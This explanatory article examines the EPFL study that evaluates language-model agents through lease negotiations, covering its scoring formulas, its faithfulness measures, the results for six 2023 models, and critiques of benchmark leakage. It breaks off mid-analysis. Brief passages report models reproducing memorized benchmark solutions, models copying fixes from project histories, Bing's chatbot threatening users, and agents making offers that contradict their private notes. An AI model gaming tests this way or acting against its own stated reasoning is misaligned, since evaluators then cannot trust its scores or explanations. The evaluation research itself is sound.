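# "Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations": The EPFL Study of AI Models That Bargain

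## The study and its argument against fixed tests

*Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, by Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), is a research paper on how to test AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most tests of these programs are lists of questions with known answers. Davidson and colleagues had the models bargain instead. In their game, one model advises a landlord and another a tenant, and they exchange messages until they settle the terms of a lease or run out of turns. The researchers scored the deals and checked whether each model's public offers matched its private notes. Six models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere, got far enough to produce results.

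The study came out of Robert West's Data Science Lab at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. It is also called LAMEN, the title of a project page from EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT). Tim R. Davidson and Veniamin Veselovsky are equal first authors. Their co-authors are Martin Josifoski, Antoine Bosselut and West, also at EPFL, with Maxime Peyrard in Grenoble and Michal Kosinski at Stanford. The official proceedings entry lists only Davidson, Veselovsky, Kosinski and West, but a footnote in the conference version refers readers to the preprint server arXiv for the updated list. The preprint dates from January 2024. The paper appeared the same year at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and the authors revised the arXiv text in February 2026.

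### Agents, agency and static benchmarks

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when someone sets it up to pursue a goal over many steps, using the result of each step in the next. Such an agent might repair a program or, as in this study, bargain for one party. In a summary for general readers, EPFL's researchers contrasted these applications, which plan and interact over long periods, with "one-shot tasks" such as answering a question.

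A static benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that stays the same each time someone tests a model.

The paper uses "agency" in its title but does not formally define it. Davidson and colleagues refer to "agent-like behavior" and to tasks that need extended interactive reasoning. In practice, agency in the study means what they measured, which is whether a model closes deals, how good those deals are for its side, whether its offers fit its notes, and whether it follows instructions. This is narrower than the word suggests, because each agent's prompt contains its goal and a table of how many points each outcome is worth. The game therefore tests how well a model pursues a goal that someone else has spelled out. It cannot show whether a model would form its own goals or keep pursuing one that nobody had written down.

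### The argument for a different kind of test

Davidson and colleagues object to fixed tests because companies seldom disclose what text they trained a model on, so an outsider cannot tell whether that text included a benchmark's questions and answers. If it did, a high score may reflect memory. They also reject keeping the questions secret, which they consider less valid and less transparent. They prefer tasks that are created anew each time someone runs the test.

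A fixed exam also stays equally hard while models keep improving, so before long every strong model scores near the top and the exam no longer separates them. If models play against one another, each new generation faces stronger opponents, and the difficulty can rise without new questions. Davidson and colleagues call this a co-evolving benchmark. They concede that a tester must pay other companies to use their models as opponents, and suggest playing against cheaper models and extrapolating the ranking with Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use.

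"Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations" argues for long exchanges because models are trained on text by a great many writers, and a model's output depends partly on which kind of writer the context leads it to imitate. A single answer is only one sample of that output. Harmful behaviour may appear occasionally, well into a long dialogue, and a tester who asks only one question will probably miss it.

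Davidson and colleagues expect agents to deal more and more with other agents, and they doubt that a model's behaviour alone, or with a copy of itself, is a good guide to how it will perform with different models. A model that concedes readily may do well in self-play, against an equally accommodating copy, but lose badly in cross-play, against a different model that exploits its concessions. Self-play can also underestimate a model that bargains poorly with itself but beats weaker opponents.

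The last part of the argument concerns alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Older game-playing programs learned one task from curated data in a closed environment, so engineers could focus on a narrow range of possible failures. A general-purpose language model learns both useful skills and bad behavior from the same large, uneven body of text. As an example of bad behavior, the paper cites press reports from February 2023 about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users. Training that suppresses such behavior may also weaken the model's skills. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a test should measure ability and alignment together.

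Several kinds of game would meet these demands, but the researchers chose negotiation partly because people do it all the time, so the results bear on work that someone might give an agent. It needs two parties and usually several rounds. It also mixes conflict with cooperation. For example, a landlord and a tenant disagree about the rent but may both want a long lease. Most earlier machine-learning research on games had dealt with pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and a model can win such games and still be very bad at finding a deal that suits both sides. The experimenter can make a negotiation harder by adding another point to settle or by changing how much each side cares about it. And if an agent writes a private note before each message, the experimenter can check the message against the note.

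Researchers had been building negotiating programs since the 1990s. Before language models, these programs could not handle ordinary language, so they exchanged offers in restricted, standard formats.

### What has happened to fixed tests since

Good recent evidence on leakage comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and it passes if the changed program satisfies tests the model never saw. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers had screened every problem. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models, but OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026.

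OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It questioned them over 15 turns for each problem, trying different approaches to find out what they had memorized. For some of the tasks, all three could reproduce either the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

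This is the danger that Davidson and colleagues described, and it affected models from three competing companies. OpenAI found signs that models do better on problems they have seen, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered or estimate how many points this added to its score.

The other half of the complaint, besides leakage, was faulty marking. OpenAI had engineers re-examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they judged 59.4% of these faulty. Some of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs, and others demanded features that the description never mentioned. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, not counting any faulty ones among the 362 that the engineers did not audit. The research group Epoch AI, which had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, now labels the benchmark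 "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Faulty marking is not part of the 2024 argument, but it did as much as leakage to discredit this benchmark. A negotiation has no hidden answer key that could be wrong, though somebody must still decide whether two agents have really agreed.

The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, is a clearer case of a test that models overtook. OpenAI had recommended it as a set of longer and more realistic programming tasks. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reported that leading models went from solving 23.3% of the public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. The same audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Part of the improvement may be spurious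 because some of the tests accepted incomplete work. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

Both of these benchmarks test agents, so a model working on one of their tasks opens files, runs commands, looks at the output and tries again. The word "static" can mean that a test reuses the same tasks for years or that it asks for only a single answer to each. These benchmarks are static only in the first sense. Long interactions may well bring out behaviour that single answers hide, but the tasks still leaked, because they were fixed and public.

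Co-evolution also may not keep negotiation challenging as models improve. A stronger opponent makes the game harder when the agents are bargaining over the rent, but easier when they share an interest. Two capable agents will find the best deal for a shared interest sooner, and that deal stays the same however capable they become.

There is also evidence that fixed questions can do more than Davidson and colleagues allowed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google gave 18 models 544 single-turn questions that most people would find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in families of four close variants and asked each one repeatedly. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, so by the usual way of scoring, the exam left them little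 room to improve when it appeared. But when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Here a fixed set of one-turn questions exposed occasional failures, and stricter scoring kept the test useful after the ordinary scores had bunched at the top. Both results weaken the claim that dynamic tests must replace fixed ones, but only partly. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so their figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Miscounting mugs is also a very different failure from offering, late in a negotiation, terms that the agent has privately ruled out, and a test of this kind doesn't measure how one model treats another.

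To protect their questions, Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of them. After its audit, OpenAI also favoured privately written tests. Two of the largest AI developers have now adopted or endorsed secrecy, a remedy that Davidson and colleagues rejected in their 2024 paper, where they noted that it reduces openness.

### Can a negotiation leak?

Davidson and colleagues wrote in their published abstract that negotiation games "side-step accidental evaluation data leakage". In an earlier abstract on the conference website, for *Evaluating Language Models Through Negotiations*, they also described the performance metrics as "difficult-to-hack", a phrase not in the published version.

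Nearly everything about the game is public. The paper's appendix contains the rules, prompts and payoff tables, and anyone can download the code. The paper adapts its rules from Rio Copa, a negotiation exercise that Columbia University published as a teaching case in 2008. *LAMEN Negotiation Transcripts*, an open dataset released on December 6, 2023, contains transcripts of 2,926 games, 942 from self-play and 1,984 from cross-play. These transcripts cannot have helped the six models in the study, which produced them, but any model trained since then may have had all of them in its training data.

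Remembering the published tables would help a model more on some issues than on others. During a game each agent sees only its own payoffs, and a good part of the skill lies in working out what the other side wants. In the published tables, landlord and tenant both earn the most points from a 36-month lease. A model that remembered this could propose 36 months in its first message and get full credit for discovering a common interest it already knew about. Remembering the rent table would help much less, because the tenant's points are the landlord's in reverse, which any sensible negotiator would guess.

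No model can memorise the conversation itself in advance, because an opponent's reply depends on the message it has just received, on which model is playing and to some degree on chance. A model could still pick up general bargaining habits from thousands of transcripts, but that is closer to practice than to cheating.

The game thus resists leakage well when the two sides' interests conflict, but poorly when they must find a shared interest. A tester can fix this in a few minutes by changing the tables, for instance so that both sides do best with a one-year lease. Davidson and colleagues recommend freshly generated tasks in their introduction, but their published experiments stick to a rental agreement whose standard tables are in print. Anyone who runs the game with those tables today is running a partly static test.

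## How the negotiation game works and what it measures

The landlord's adviser and the tenant's adviser receive the same rules and the same list of issues to settle. Each tries to score as high as it can on its own private payoff table, but both score zero if they leave any issue open.

The rules forbid agents from changing their payoffs, inventing new issues, offering side payments or proposing values outside their tables.

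### One game, turn by turn

On its turn, an agent first writes a private note. The agent is prompted to recall the rules and its payoffs, think about the conversation so far and its strategy, and finish with an acceptable offer for every issue. It then writes a public message, which should bring at least one issue closer to a settlement. The other agent sees only the message and takes its turn in the same way. The game ends when both agents have written the sentence "We agree on all issues", or after ten rounds.

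Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a short exchange. The landlord's adviser notes that $1,300 a month would be acceptable and opens by asking for $1,500. The tenant's adviser notes that $1,000 would be acceptable and proposes $1,100. The landlord's adviser then offers three days of subletting in return for $1,300 rent, the tenant's adviser accepts, and both declare agreement. Under the paper's standard tables, this is a poor deal for the tenant, who scores 2 out of 10 on rent and 3 out of 10 on subletting.

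The prompts limit each note and each message to 64 words, but models can ignore the limit, and the researchers count how often this happens. When an agent writes a message, it sees all the earlier messages and its own latest note. When it writes a note, it sees the messages but none of its earlier notes. The researchers chose these settings after trial runs, mostly with GPT-3.5. Agents that could not see all the earlier messages lost track of the negotiation and never recovered. Agents reached agreement most often when they wrote each note without seeing their earlier ones. When writing messages, they did better seeing only their latest note than seeing all their notes or none.

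The agents also see the current round number, and they read the conversation as a transcript instead of taking part in a chat. The researchers used a transcript because only some companies' software could handle a direct chat between two agents and an organiser, and because they worried that a model trained to be honest and agreeable with human users might carry those habits into the bargaining. Some of these choices suited certain models better than others and may have affected the rankings.

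The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to a low 0.2. Because some randomness remained, they averaged results over at least 25 runs for each model except GPT-4, which had just over 15 because it cost more to run.

Every model played both landlord and tenant, and went first in some games and second in others. An opening offer can act as an anchor that pulls the final deal towards it, so the researchers averaged the results to keep the advantage of going first out of the comparison between models. Averaging doesn't make the deals themselves less arbitrary, however. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that such anchors heavily influenced the agreements more recent models reached, more than the value each side placed on the terms did.

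### What a deal is worth

Rents in the standard table run from $500 to $1,500 in steps of $100. The landlord gets 0 points at $500 and 10 at $1,500, and the tenant gets the reverse. A rent of $900 is therefore worth 4 points to the landlord and 6 to the tenant, or 0.4 and 0.6 on the study's scale from 0 to 1. Rent is a distributive issue, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so the two scores always add up to 1. Subletting is also distributive. The agents can allow between 0 and 10 days a year, and each extra day moves one point from the landlord to the tenant.

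The length of the lease is a compatible issue, because both sides want the same outcome. It runs from 6 to 36 months in steps of three, and both sides' points rise from 0 to 10 as it gets longer. A game with one distributive and one compatible issue is a mixture game. When there are several issues, an agent's score is the weighted sum of its scores on each, with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, a rent of $900 and a 36-month lease give:

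- landlord: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.7
- tenant: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.8

If they settle on 24 months instead, which is worth 6 points to each, both scores fall by 0.2, to 0.5 and 0.6. An agent can reach this outcome if it assumes the other side wants the opposite of what it wants and "concedes" months that neither side wanted to give up.

In an integrative game the sides weight the issues differently. Suppose that the landlord puts a weight of 0.7 on rent and 0.3 on subletting, and the tenant 0.3 on rent and 0.7 on subletting. (These weights are only an illustration.) If they split both issues down the middle, at $1,000 and five days, each side scores 0.5. If they trade whole issues, so that the landlord gets a rent of $1,500 and the tenant gets all ten days of subletting, the scores are:

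- landlord: 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- tenant: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7

Both agents are better off with this trade, although they have opposite interests on each issue taken separately. The weights are also private, so an agent can find the trade only by working out from the conversation which issues the other side cares about more.

### The best equal deal

To judge how well two agents have done in an integrative game, one needs to know how well they could have done. The paper gives a formula for the best payoff that both sides can get equally. Let *a* be the weight that the landlord puts on an issue, *b* the weight that the tenant puts on it, and *x* the share of the issue that goes to the landlord, which leaves 1 − *x* for the tenant. The issue then adds this much to the two sides' combined score:

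*ax* + *b*(1 − *x*)

If *a* is larger than *b*, this sum is greatest when the landlord gets the whole issue, and if *b* is larger, when the tenant does. Either way the issue contributes the larger of the two weights. The highest possible combined score is therefore the sum of the larger weights over all issues, and an equal share is half of that:

best equal payoff = ½ × Σ max(*a*, *b*)

In the example above, this is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7, so trading whole issues was the best they could do. The formula gives 0.5 when both sides have the same weights, and 1 when each side cares only about the issue that doesn't matter to the other.

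Davidson and colleagues state that the two sides can always divide the issues so that each gets exactly this half, which is true when the weights mirror each other but not in general. Suppose the landlord's weights are 0.9 on rent and 0.1 on subletting, and the tenant's are 0.5 and 0.5. The formula gives ½ × (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.7. But the highest combined score requires the landlord to win the rent outright and the tenant the subletting, which leaves them with 0.9 and 0.5. To equalize the scores, the landlord must accept a lower rent, and each $100 reduction lowers the landlord's score by 0.09 but raises the tenant's by only 0.05. The scores become equal at about 0.64. The formula therefore gives an upper limit that some pairs cannot reach, and judging those pairs against it would penalize them for missing points that were never available.

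The formula doesn't work at all with a compatible issue, because it assumes that the tenant gets whatever the landlord doesn't. In the mixture game with equal weights, it gives 0.5, but a rent of $1,000 and a 36-month lease give both sides 0.75.

The paper acknowledges this failure and adds a harder case. One side puts a third of its weight on the compatible issue and two thirds on the distributive one, and the other side does the reverse. Both should take the compatible issue in full. If the first side also wins the whole distributive issue, the scores are 1 and 0.67, the highest possible total. If they insist on equal scores, each gets 0.78, and the total is a little lower. Which deal is better depends on how much equality is worth. Bargaining theorists have proposed several answers, and Davidson and colleagues do not choose among them.

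### Agreements and payoffs

The study distinguishes between soft and hard agreements. In a soft agreement, both agents have written the same acceptable terms in their private notes, say $1,000 and 36 months. In a hard agreement, both have also used the required sentence. If both agents declare that they agree but their notes differ, with $1,100 in one and $1,000 in the other, the game ends and neither scores anything.

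The researchers considered tracking offers through the public conversation but found this too error-prone to automate. They kept the soft category because a hard agreement depends heavily on whether a model produces a fixed sentence. They expected hard agreements to become the standard measure as models improved. The main payoff results count soft agreements.

U is a model's average payoff over all its games, with failed negotiations counted as zero. U\* is its average over the games that ended in agreement. If a model reaches agreement in four games out of ten and averages 0.75 in those four, its U\* is 0.75 and its U is 0.3. U is roughly the agreement rate multiplied by U\*. In their summary, the EPFL researchers compare the two scores to recall (the share of relevant material that a search finds) and precision (the share of what it finds that is relevant). A very agreeable model can get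 a high U by closing many mediocre deals, while a tough negotiator may have a high U\* and a low U because many of its negotiations fail.

A U\* of 0.5 also means different things in different games. In self-play over the rent alone, the two sides' scores always average 0.5, so U\* is uninformative and only the agreement rate matters. When the only issue is the length of the lease, 0.5 is a bad result because both sides could have scored 1.

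### Faithfulness and instructions

Internal faithfulness is how often an agent's public offers respect the terms it privately called acceptable. If the landlord's agent privately notes that $1,300 is acceptable and then offers the flat for $1,100, the offer is unfaithful. Asking for $1,500 is still faithful because it is better for the landlord than $1,300, so the measure does not penalize ordinary bluffing.

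External faithfulness compares an agent's offers with its own estimate of what the other side would accept. The researchers return to the point just before an offer and ask the agent to name terms its opponent would accept. If the landlord's adviser thinks the tenant would pay $1,200 and then asks for only $1,000, the offer counts as a breach. The paper reports this score only for self-play, and *LAMEN Negotiation Transcripts* lists files of these questions only for those games.

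Three further scores measure whether a model follows instructions. Two record how well it keeps its notes and its messages within 64 words. In trial runs with a 128-word limit, the texts mostly averaged between 50 and 80 words. Davidson and colleagues later thought the limit should have grown with the number of issues. The third score is the share of notes in which the agent lists its acceptable offers in JSON, a standard format for labelled data, so that a simple program can read them.

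None of these scores measures whether the models follow the rules of the negotiation. In their first preprint, Davidson and colleagues mentioned tracking violations, such as offers outside the payoff tables, as a possible extension. They also printed part of a suspicious game that Cohere's small model command-light played against itself. Both agents kept noting a rent of $1,425 and a lease of 32 months as their terms, though neither value is in the tables.

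### Consistency and cause

In research on language models, an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The study measures a weaker property, whether two pieces of text from the same agent fit together. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argued that a whole family of tests also measures only self-consistency. They argued that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model may produce its answer in one way and its explanation in another.

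*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends some of these tests. If changing part of the input changes the model's output, the model depends on that part, and a researcher can check whether the explanation mentions it. This defence is reasonable, but it does not help the negotiation study, whose faithfulness scores are computed by comparing notes with offers, without changing anything. The closest thing to an experiment is the trial in which agents bargained better with their latest note in view than with no notes. It suggests that the notes affected the bargaining in general, but it can't show that a particular note led to a particular offer.

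A stronger test would be to change the landlord's $1,300 in the note to $1,100 before the agent writes its message, and see whether its offer drops. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, describes a related method: change the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried something similar with the model gpt-oss-20b navigating a small maze. When they inserted reasoning from one decision into another and made the model move at once, its move followed the inserted reasoning, so written reasoning can steer an agent. But they also interrupted the model at many points to see which move it would make, and its preferred move had typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, almost always before the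 text committed to a move. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Navigating a maze is very different from negotiating a lease, but the result gives some reason to suspect that an "acceptable offer" at the end of a note may record a choice the agent has already made.

The phrase "an acceptable offer" in the note prompt is also ambiguous. It could mean either the worst terms the agent would take or the terms it hopes to get. In the paper's illustration, the tenant's adviser notes $1,000 and then proposes $1,100, which is a breach by the study's definition. If the $1,000 was a target, the agent was only making a normal concession. But a landlord's adviser that wrote $500 in every note would get a perfect score for internal faithfulness whatever rent it proposed, though its notes would seldom match the tenant's and it would reach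 few agreements.

External faithfulness also doesn't test whether the agent's estimate of the other side is right, even though the researchers had both payoff tables. An agent that completely misjudges its opponent can score 1 if it acts on its mistake. A correct estimate doesn't guarantee good bargaining either. When Cosentino and colleagues told agents what their opponents wanted, the agents took it into account early and accurately in their reasoning, but they did not reliably get better deals. They often responded to the other side's wishes without asking for something valuable in return.

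Soft agreements have a similar weakness, because they are based on notes that the other agent never sees. If both agents note $1,000 as acceptable while one publicly asks for $1,200 and the other offers $800, the study can record a deal that neither of them knows about. It can also miss a possible deal when a landlord would take $900 and a tenant would pay $1,100, because their notes do not match.

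GPT-3.5, one of the models being evaluated, also helped score the games. A simple program read the acceptable offers in the notes, and GPT-3.5 took over when the program failed. This probably had little effect on agreements and payoffs, since every model that qualified formatted more than 90% of its notes correctly. But GPT-3.5 also extracted all the offers from the freely worded public messages, and both faithfulness scores depend on those readings. If it misread an offer, a faithful agent could look unfaithful, and it may have read its own phrasing more accurately than that of other models. Because the transcripts are public, anyone could check a sample of its readings by hand.

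## What six models did against themselves and each other

The models date from 2023 and have long since been replaced, so the results don't describe current models. To qualify, a model had to reach at least one agreement in ten negotiations with a copy of itself over a single distributive issue. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's chat-bison, and Cohere's command and command-light qualified. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which anyone could download, did not. They mixed up which side they were on and introduced issues that weren't part of the negotiation, such as a pet fee. The smaller versions did worse than the larger ones.

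This was a low bar, but a model could still fail it by chance. Command later reached agreement in only 10% of its games over a single distributive issue, and a model with that rate would fail a ten-game qualifier about one time in three. In the abstract of the first version, Davidson and colleagues wrote that open-source models could not complete the tasks. In the current abstract, they claim only that, among the models tested, the closed ones alone could. The narrower wording is right, because LLaMA 2 was the only open family in the test.

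All six qualifying models played against themselves, and five also played against each other. The researchers dropped command-light from cross-play after reading its transcripts, including the one with the impossible $1,425 rent. They had run several of its experiments in parallel and suspected that Cohere's system might have reused stored replies.

The models played six kinds of game: one distributive issue, one compatible issue, two distributive issues, a mixture of the two types, and integrative versions of the last two. *LAMEN Negotiation Transcripts* contains 942 self-play games, an average of about 26 per model for each kind of game, which is consistent with the stated number of runs.

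### Each model against its own copy

These are the self-play averages that Davidson and colleagues report over all games:

| Model | Internal faithfulness | External faithfulness | Notes within word limit | Soft agreement | Hard agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 28% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 46% | 40% |
| Claude 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 61% | 26% |
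| command | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 36% | 18% |
| command-light | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 49% | 22% |
| chat-bison | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 19% | 10% |

GPT-4 followed its instructions almost perfectly, and its offers were consistent with both its own notes and its estimates of the other side. But it closed few deals and used 9.6 of the ten rounds on average. Claude 2 ignored the word limit in more than nine out of ten notes but reached the most soft agreements. In more than half of these, at least one side never produced the required sentence, so GPT-3.5 came first on hard agreements. GPT-3.5 was also the fastest, at 6.3 rounds.

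The 28% for GPT-4 is odd, because the paper also gives an agreement rate for each kind of game, and the plain average of GPT-4's six rates is 42%. For every other model, that average is within seven points of the summary figure. GPT-4 may have played many more of the hard games than the easy ones, which would lower its overall rate. At 42% it would rank fourth of six instead of fifth, still well behind Claude 2.

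When the length of the lease was the only issue, both sides wanted 36 months. GPT-4 reached agreement in 58% of these games with a U\* of 0.99, so it nearly always found the best deal when it agreed. Claude 2 agreed in 75%, but with a U\* of 0.61, the equivalent of a 24-month lease. GPT-3.5 and command both averaged 0.78, or between 29 and 30 months. If failures count as zero, GPT-4 averaged 0.57, GPT-3.5 0.54 and Claude 2 0.46.

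GPT-4 failed to reach agreement with a copy of itself in 42% of games in which the two had no conflicting interests. Some of these failures may come from the scoring, which requires identical terms in both notes.

Adding rent to the lease negotiation lowered the quality of the deals surprisingly little. If the two issues carry equal weight, the rent adds 0.25 to a model's average self-play score whatever the agents decide, since one copy's loss is the other's gain, and the rest of U\* must come from the lease. GPT-4's U\* of 0.72 therefore implies a score of 0.94 on the lease, GPT-3.5's 0.64 implies 0.78, and Claude 2's 0.57 implies 0.64. All three are close to what the models scored on the lease alone. But the share of games that ended in a deal fell from 58% to 44% for GPT-4, from 69% to 38% for GPT-3.5, and from 75% to 56% for Claude 2.

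Davidson and colleagues write that adding a second issue to the negotiation lowered agreement rates for all models. In their figures, averaged over the kinds of game, the rate fell for five of the six. Command-light's rose from about 41% to 52%, though its transcripts are the suspect ones.

### Two verdicts on cooperation

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models "struggle to cooperate" in the integrative game with two distributive issues, where both agents can gain by trading. EPFL's summary for general readers is more positive: "Most models take advantage of cooperative opportunities."

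An even split is worth 0.5 to each side. Command had a U\* of 0.56, GPT-3.5 0.55, Claude 2 0.53, GPT-4 and chat-bison 0.52, and command-light 0.45. Five of the six scored above 0.5, so most models did gain something, but the gains were very small, which is the basis of the paper's verdict.

The share of the possible gain that a U\* of 0.55 represents depends on the weights. If the two sides have mirrored weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the best equal payoff is 0.6, and a U\* of 0.55 captures half of the possible gain over 0.5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best is 0.7 and the same U\* captures a quarter. With 0.9 and 0.1, it captures an eighth. Judging how badly the models did therefore requires the weights that the researchers used. The paper gives the formula for the best payoff but not those weights, though the configuration files released with the transcripts may record them.

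GPT-4's figure is weak evidence in any case, because GPT-4 reached agreement in 5% of these games, or one deal out of fifteen or twenty.

The mixture games give some support to the gloomier verdict. When the researchers gave the two sides different weights on rent and lease length, U\* fell for all six models, including from 0.72 to 0.63 for GPT-4 and from 0.64 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5. If the weights mirrored each other, the best attainable average had gone up, because the side that cared more about the rent could now win it. The inference that the models did worse when they had more to gain also depends on the missing weights, since there would have been less to gain if both sides had cared mainly about the rent.

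### Model against model

The researchers divided the cross-play games into competitive games, which had only distributive issues and gave both sides the same weights, and cooperative games, in which both sides could do better than an even split. They judged GPT-3.5 the strongest negotiator overall, "leading almost every category".

That is generous. Counting failed games as zero, GPT-3.5 had the highest average payoff in three of the four groups:

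- one issue, competitive: 0.34, against 0.29 for Claude 2
- one issue, cooperative: 0.52, against 0.50 for chat-bison
- two issues, cooperative: 0.26, against 0.25 for Claude 2

Only the first of these leads is larger than the standard errors, which indicate how far an average might be off by chance. GPT-3.5 came fourth of five in competitive games over two issues, with 0.19.

Most of GPT-3.5's competitive advantage also came from one opponent, command. When the two reached a deal, GPT-3.5 took 0.68 of the points on offer. It took 0.57 against GPT-4 and exactly half against Claude 2 and chat-bison. If only hard agreements count, its share against command rises to 0.77, but GPT-3.5 falls slightly behind both Claude 2 and chat-bison.

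Agreement rates changed when models negotiated with each other instead of with copies of themselves. Chat-bison's rate rose from 19% in self-play to 43% in cross-play, while Claude 2's fell from 61% to 50%. Davidson and colleagues cite Claude 2's drop in the rankings as a reason to test models against others, but chat-bison is a better example. Claude 2 slipped to third in one-issue games, but it led in both groups of two-issue games and still had the highest agreement rate overall.

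### Did GPT-4 lose to weaker models?

The abstract lists as a noteworthy finding that "even the most powerful models sometimes 'lose' to weaker opponents". The clearest case is GPT-4 against GPT-3.5. In competitive games that ended in agreement, GPT-3.5 took 0.57 and GPT-4 took 0.43, with a standard error of 0.06. Each score is 0.07 from an even split, little more than one standard error. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. Counting only hard agreements, the split is 0.58 to 0.42, with a standard error of 0.05. This is somewhat stronger evidence, but those deals come from the same set of games.

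The printed errors may also be too small. Claude 2 reached agreement in 88% of games over a single distributive issue, with a printed error of 0.00, but 26 independent games at that rate would give an error of about 0.06. Presumably the researchers calculated the errors from a few group averages, such as those for the two starting positions, which happened to match. An error calculated from so few averages is itself very uncertain.

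Every model that qualified was available only through paid services, and the researchers write that the cost limited the number of experiments and kept them from narrowing their margins of error. GPT-4, whose result surprised them most, was the most expensive, so they measured it least precisely.

GPT-4 had no clear advantage over any opponent in competitive games, where its share ranged from 0.43 against GPT-3.5 to 0.53 against chat-bison. This is notable for a model that led on faithfulness and instruction-following, whether or not it lost.

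In cooperative games, deals with GPT-4 tended to be better for both sides, a pattern the paper's discussion of winning and losing doesn't mention. The two sides' combined earnings from completed deals were between 1.33 and 1.44 in the four pairings that included GPT-4, and between 1.17 and 1.32 in the six that didn't. GPT-3.5, for example, earned 0.75 in its deals with GPT-4 but only 0.63 or 0.64 with any other model.

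Pairings with GPT-4 also reached agreement less often, in about 37% of cooperative games compared with about 50% for other pairings. Their deals may have been better partly because GPT-4's negotiations succeeded mainly when a good deal was easy to find. When failed negotiations are counted as zero, the pairings without GPT-4 earned more in total.

### Whose settings?

Davidson and colleagues tuned the game mainly on GPT-3.5, which went on to perform best. To reduce the risk of fitting the game to one model, they also ran "a more limited sweep" on GPT-4, chat-bison and Claude 2. Command, the opponent GPT-3.5 beat most heavily, is not among the models they list.

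In one trial, the prompt left out the round number, and GPT-4 often failed to finish negotiating. Its agents would get close, say $900 against $1,000, and then edge towards the middle with offers such as $925 and $942 until time ran out. The rules forbade both offers because neither amount was in the rent table. The researchers note that this is a sensible way to bargain if the talks might go on forever.

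The researchers hesitated to show the models the round number because a known last round changes the game. Whoever speaks last can offer terms barely better than nothing, since a refusal leaves the other side with zero. But showing it raised GPT-4's agreement rate by "almost 50%" and made little difference to GPT-3.5's, so they showed it to every model. The figure could mean a relative increase or 50 percentage points. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they call a rise from 0.44 to 0.49 a 5% increase, which suggests they mean percentage points.

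That smaller rise came when GPT-3.5 negotiated in a direct chat, the format the researchers decided against. So the two choices with the best-documented effects both put GPT-3.5 at a disadvantage, because one helped its strongest rival and the other lowered its own result by five points. This is a reason to doubt that the tuning put GPT-3.5 in first place.

It doesn't make the ranking robust, though. Other changes that sound more important had almost no effect. GPT-3.5 agents told that they were expert negotiators had an average payoff of 0.52 (error 0.04), and those told that they were awful had 0.50 (error 0.05). Letting the agents see each other's payoffs raised the agreement rate only from 40% to 42.5%. Since the round number matters much more than the other side's payoffs, it's hard to guess which untested setting would have improved the results of Claude 2 or command.

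Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts would probably have suited each model better. To limit this problem, they kept the models' randomness low and averaged over many runs. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but a prompt that suits one model better than another does so in every run. Some leads are as small as 0.01 and 0.02, so different prompts could easily change the order of the five models.

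### Strong models as teachers

In cross-play, the models that had respected the word limits appeared to follow them less closely, and those that had ignored the limits appeared to improve. GPT-4's score for keeping its notes short fell from 1.00 to 0.78, while Claude 2's rose from 0.08 to 0.37. In the first version of the paper, Davidson and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were copying each other. They removed that claim from the current version but still call the cross-play results "promising evidence" that strong models could teach weaker ones.

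There is a duller possibility. Suppose that nobody's behavior changed at all, and that the score for each cross-play game covers the notes of both players together. GPT-4's score would then be halfway between its own self-play score and the average of its four opponents' scores:

- GPT-4: ½ × (1.00 + 0.47) ≈ 0.74, against a published 0.78
- Claude 2: ½ × (0.08 + 0.70) = 0.39, against a published 0.37

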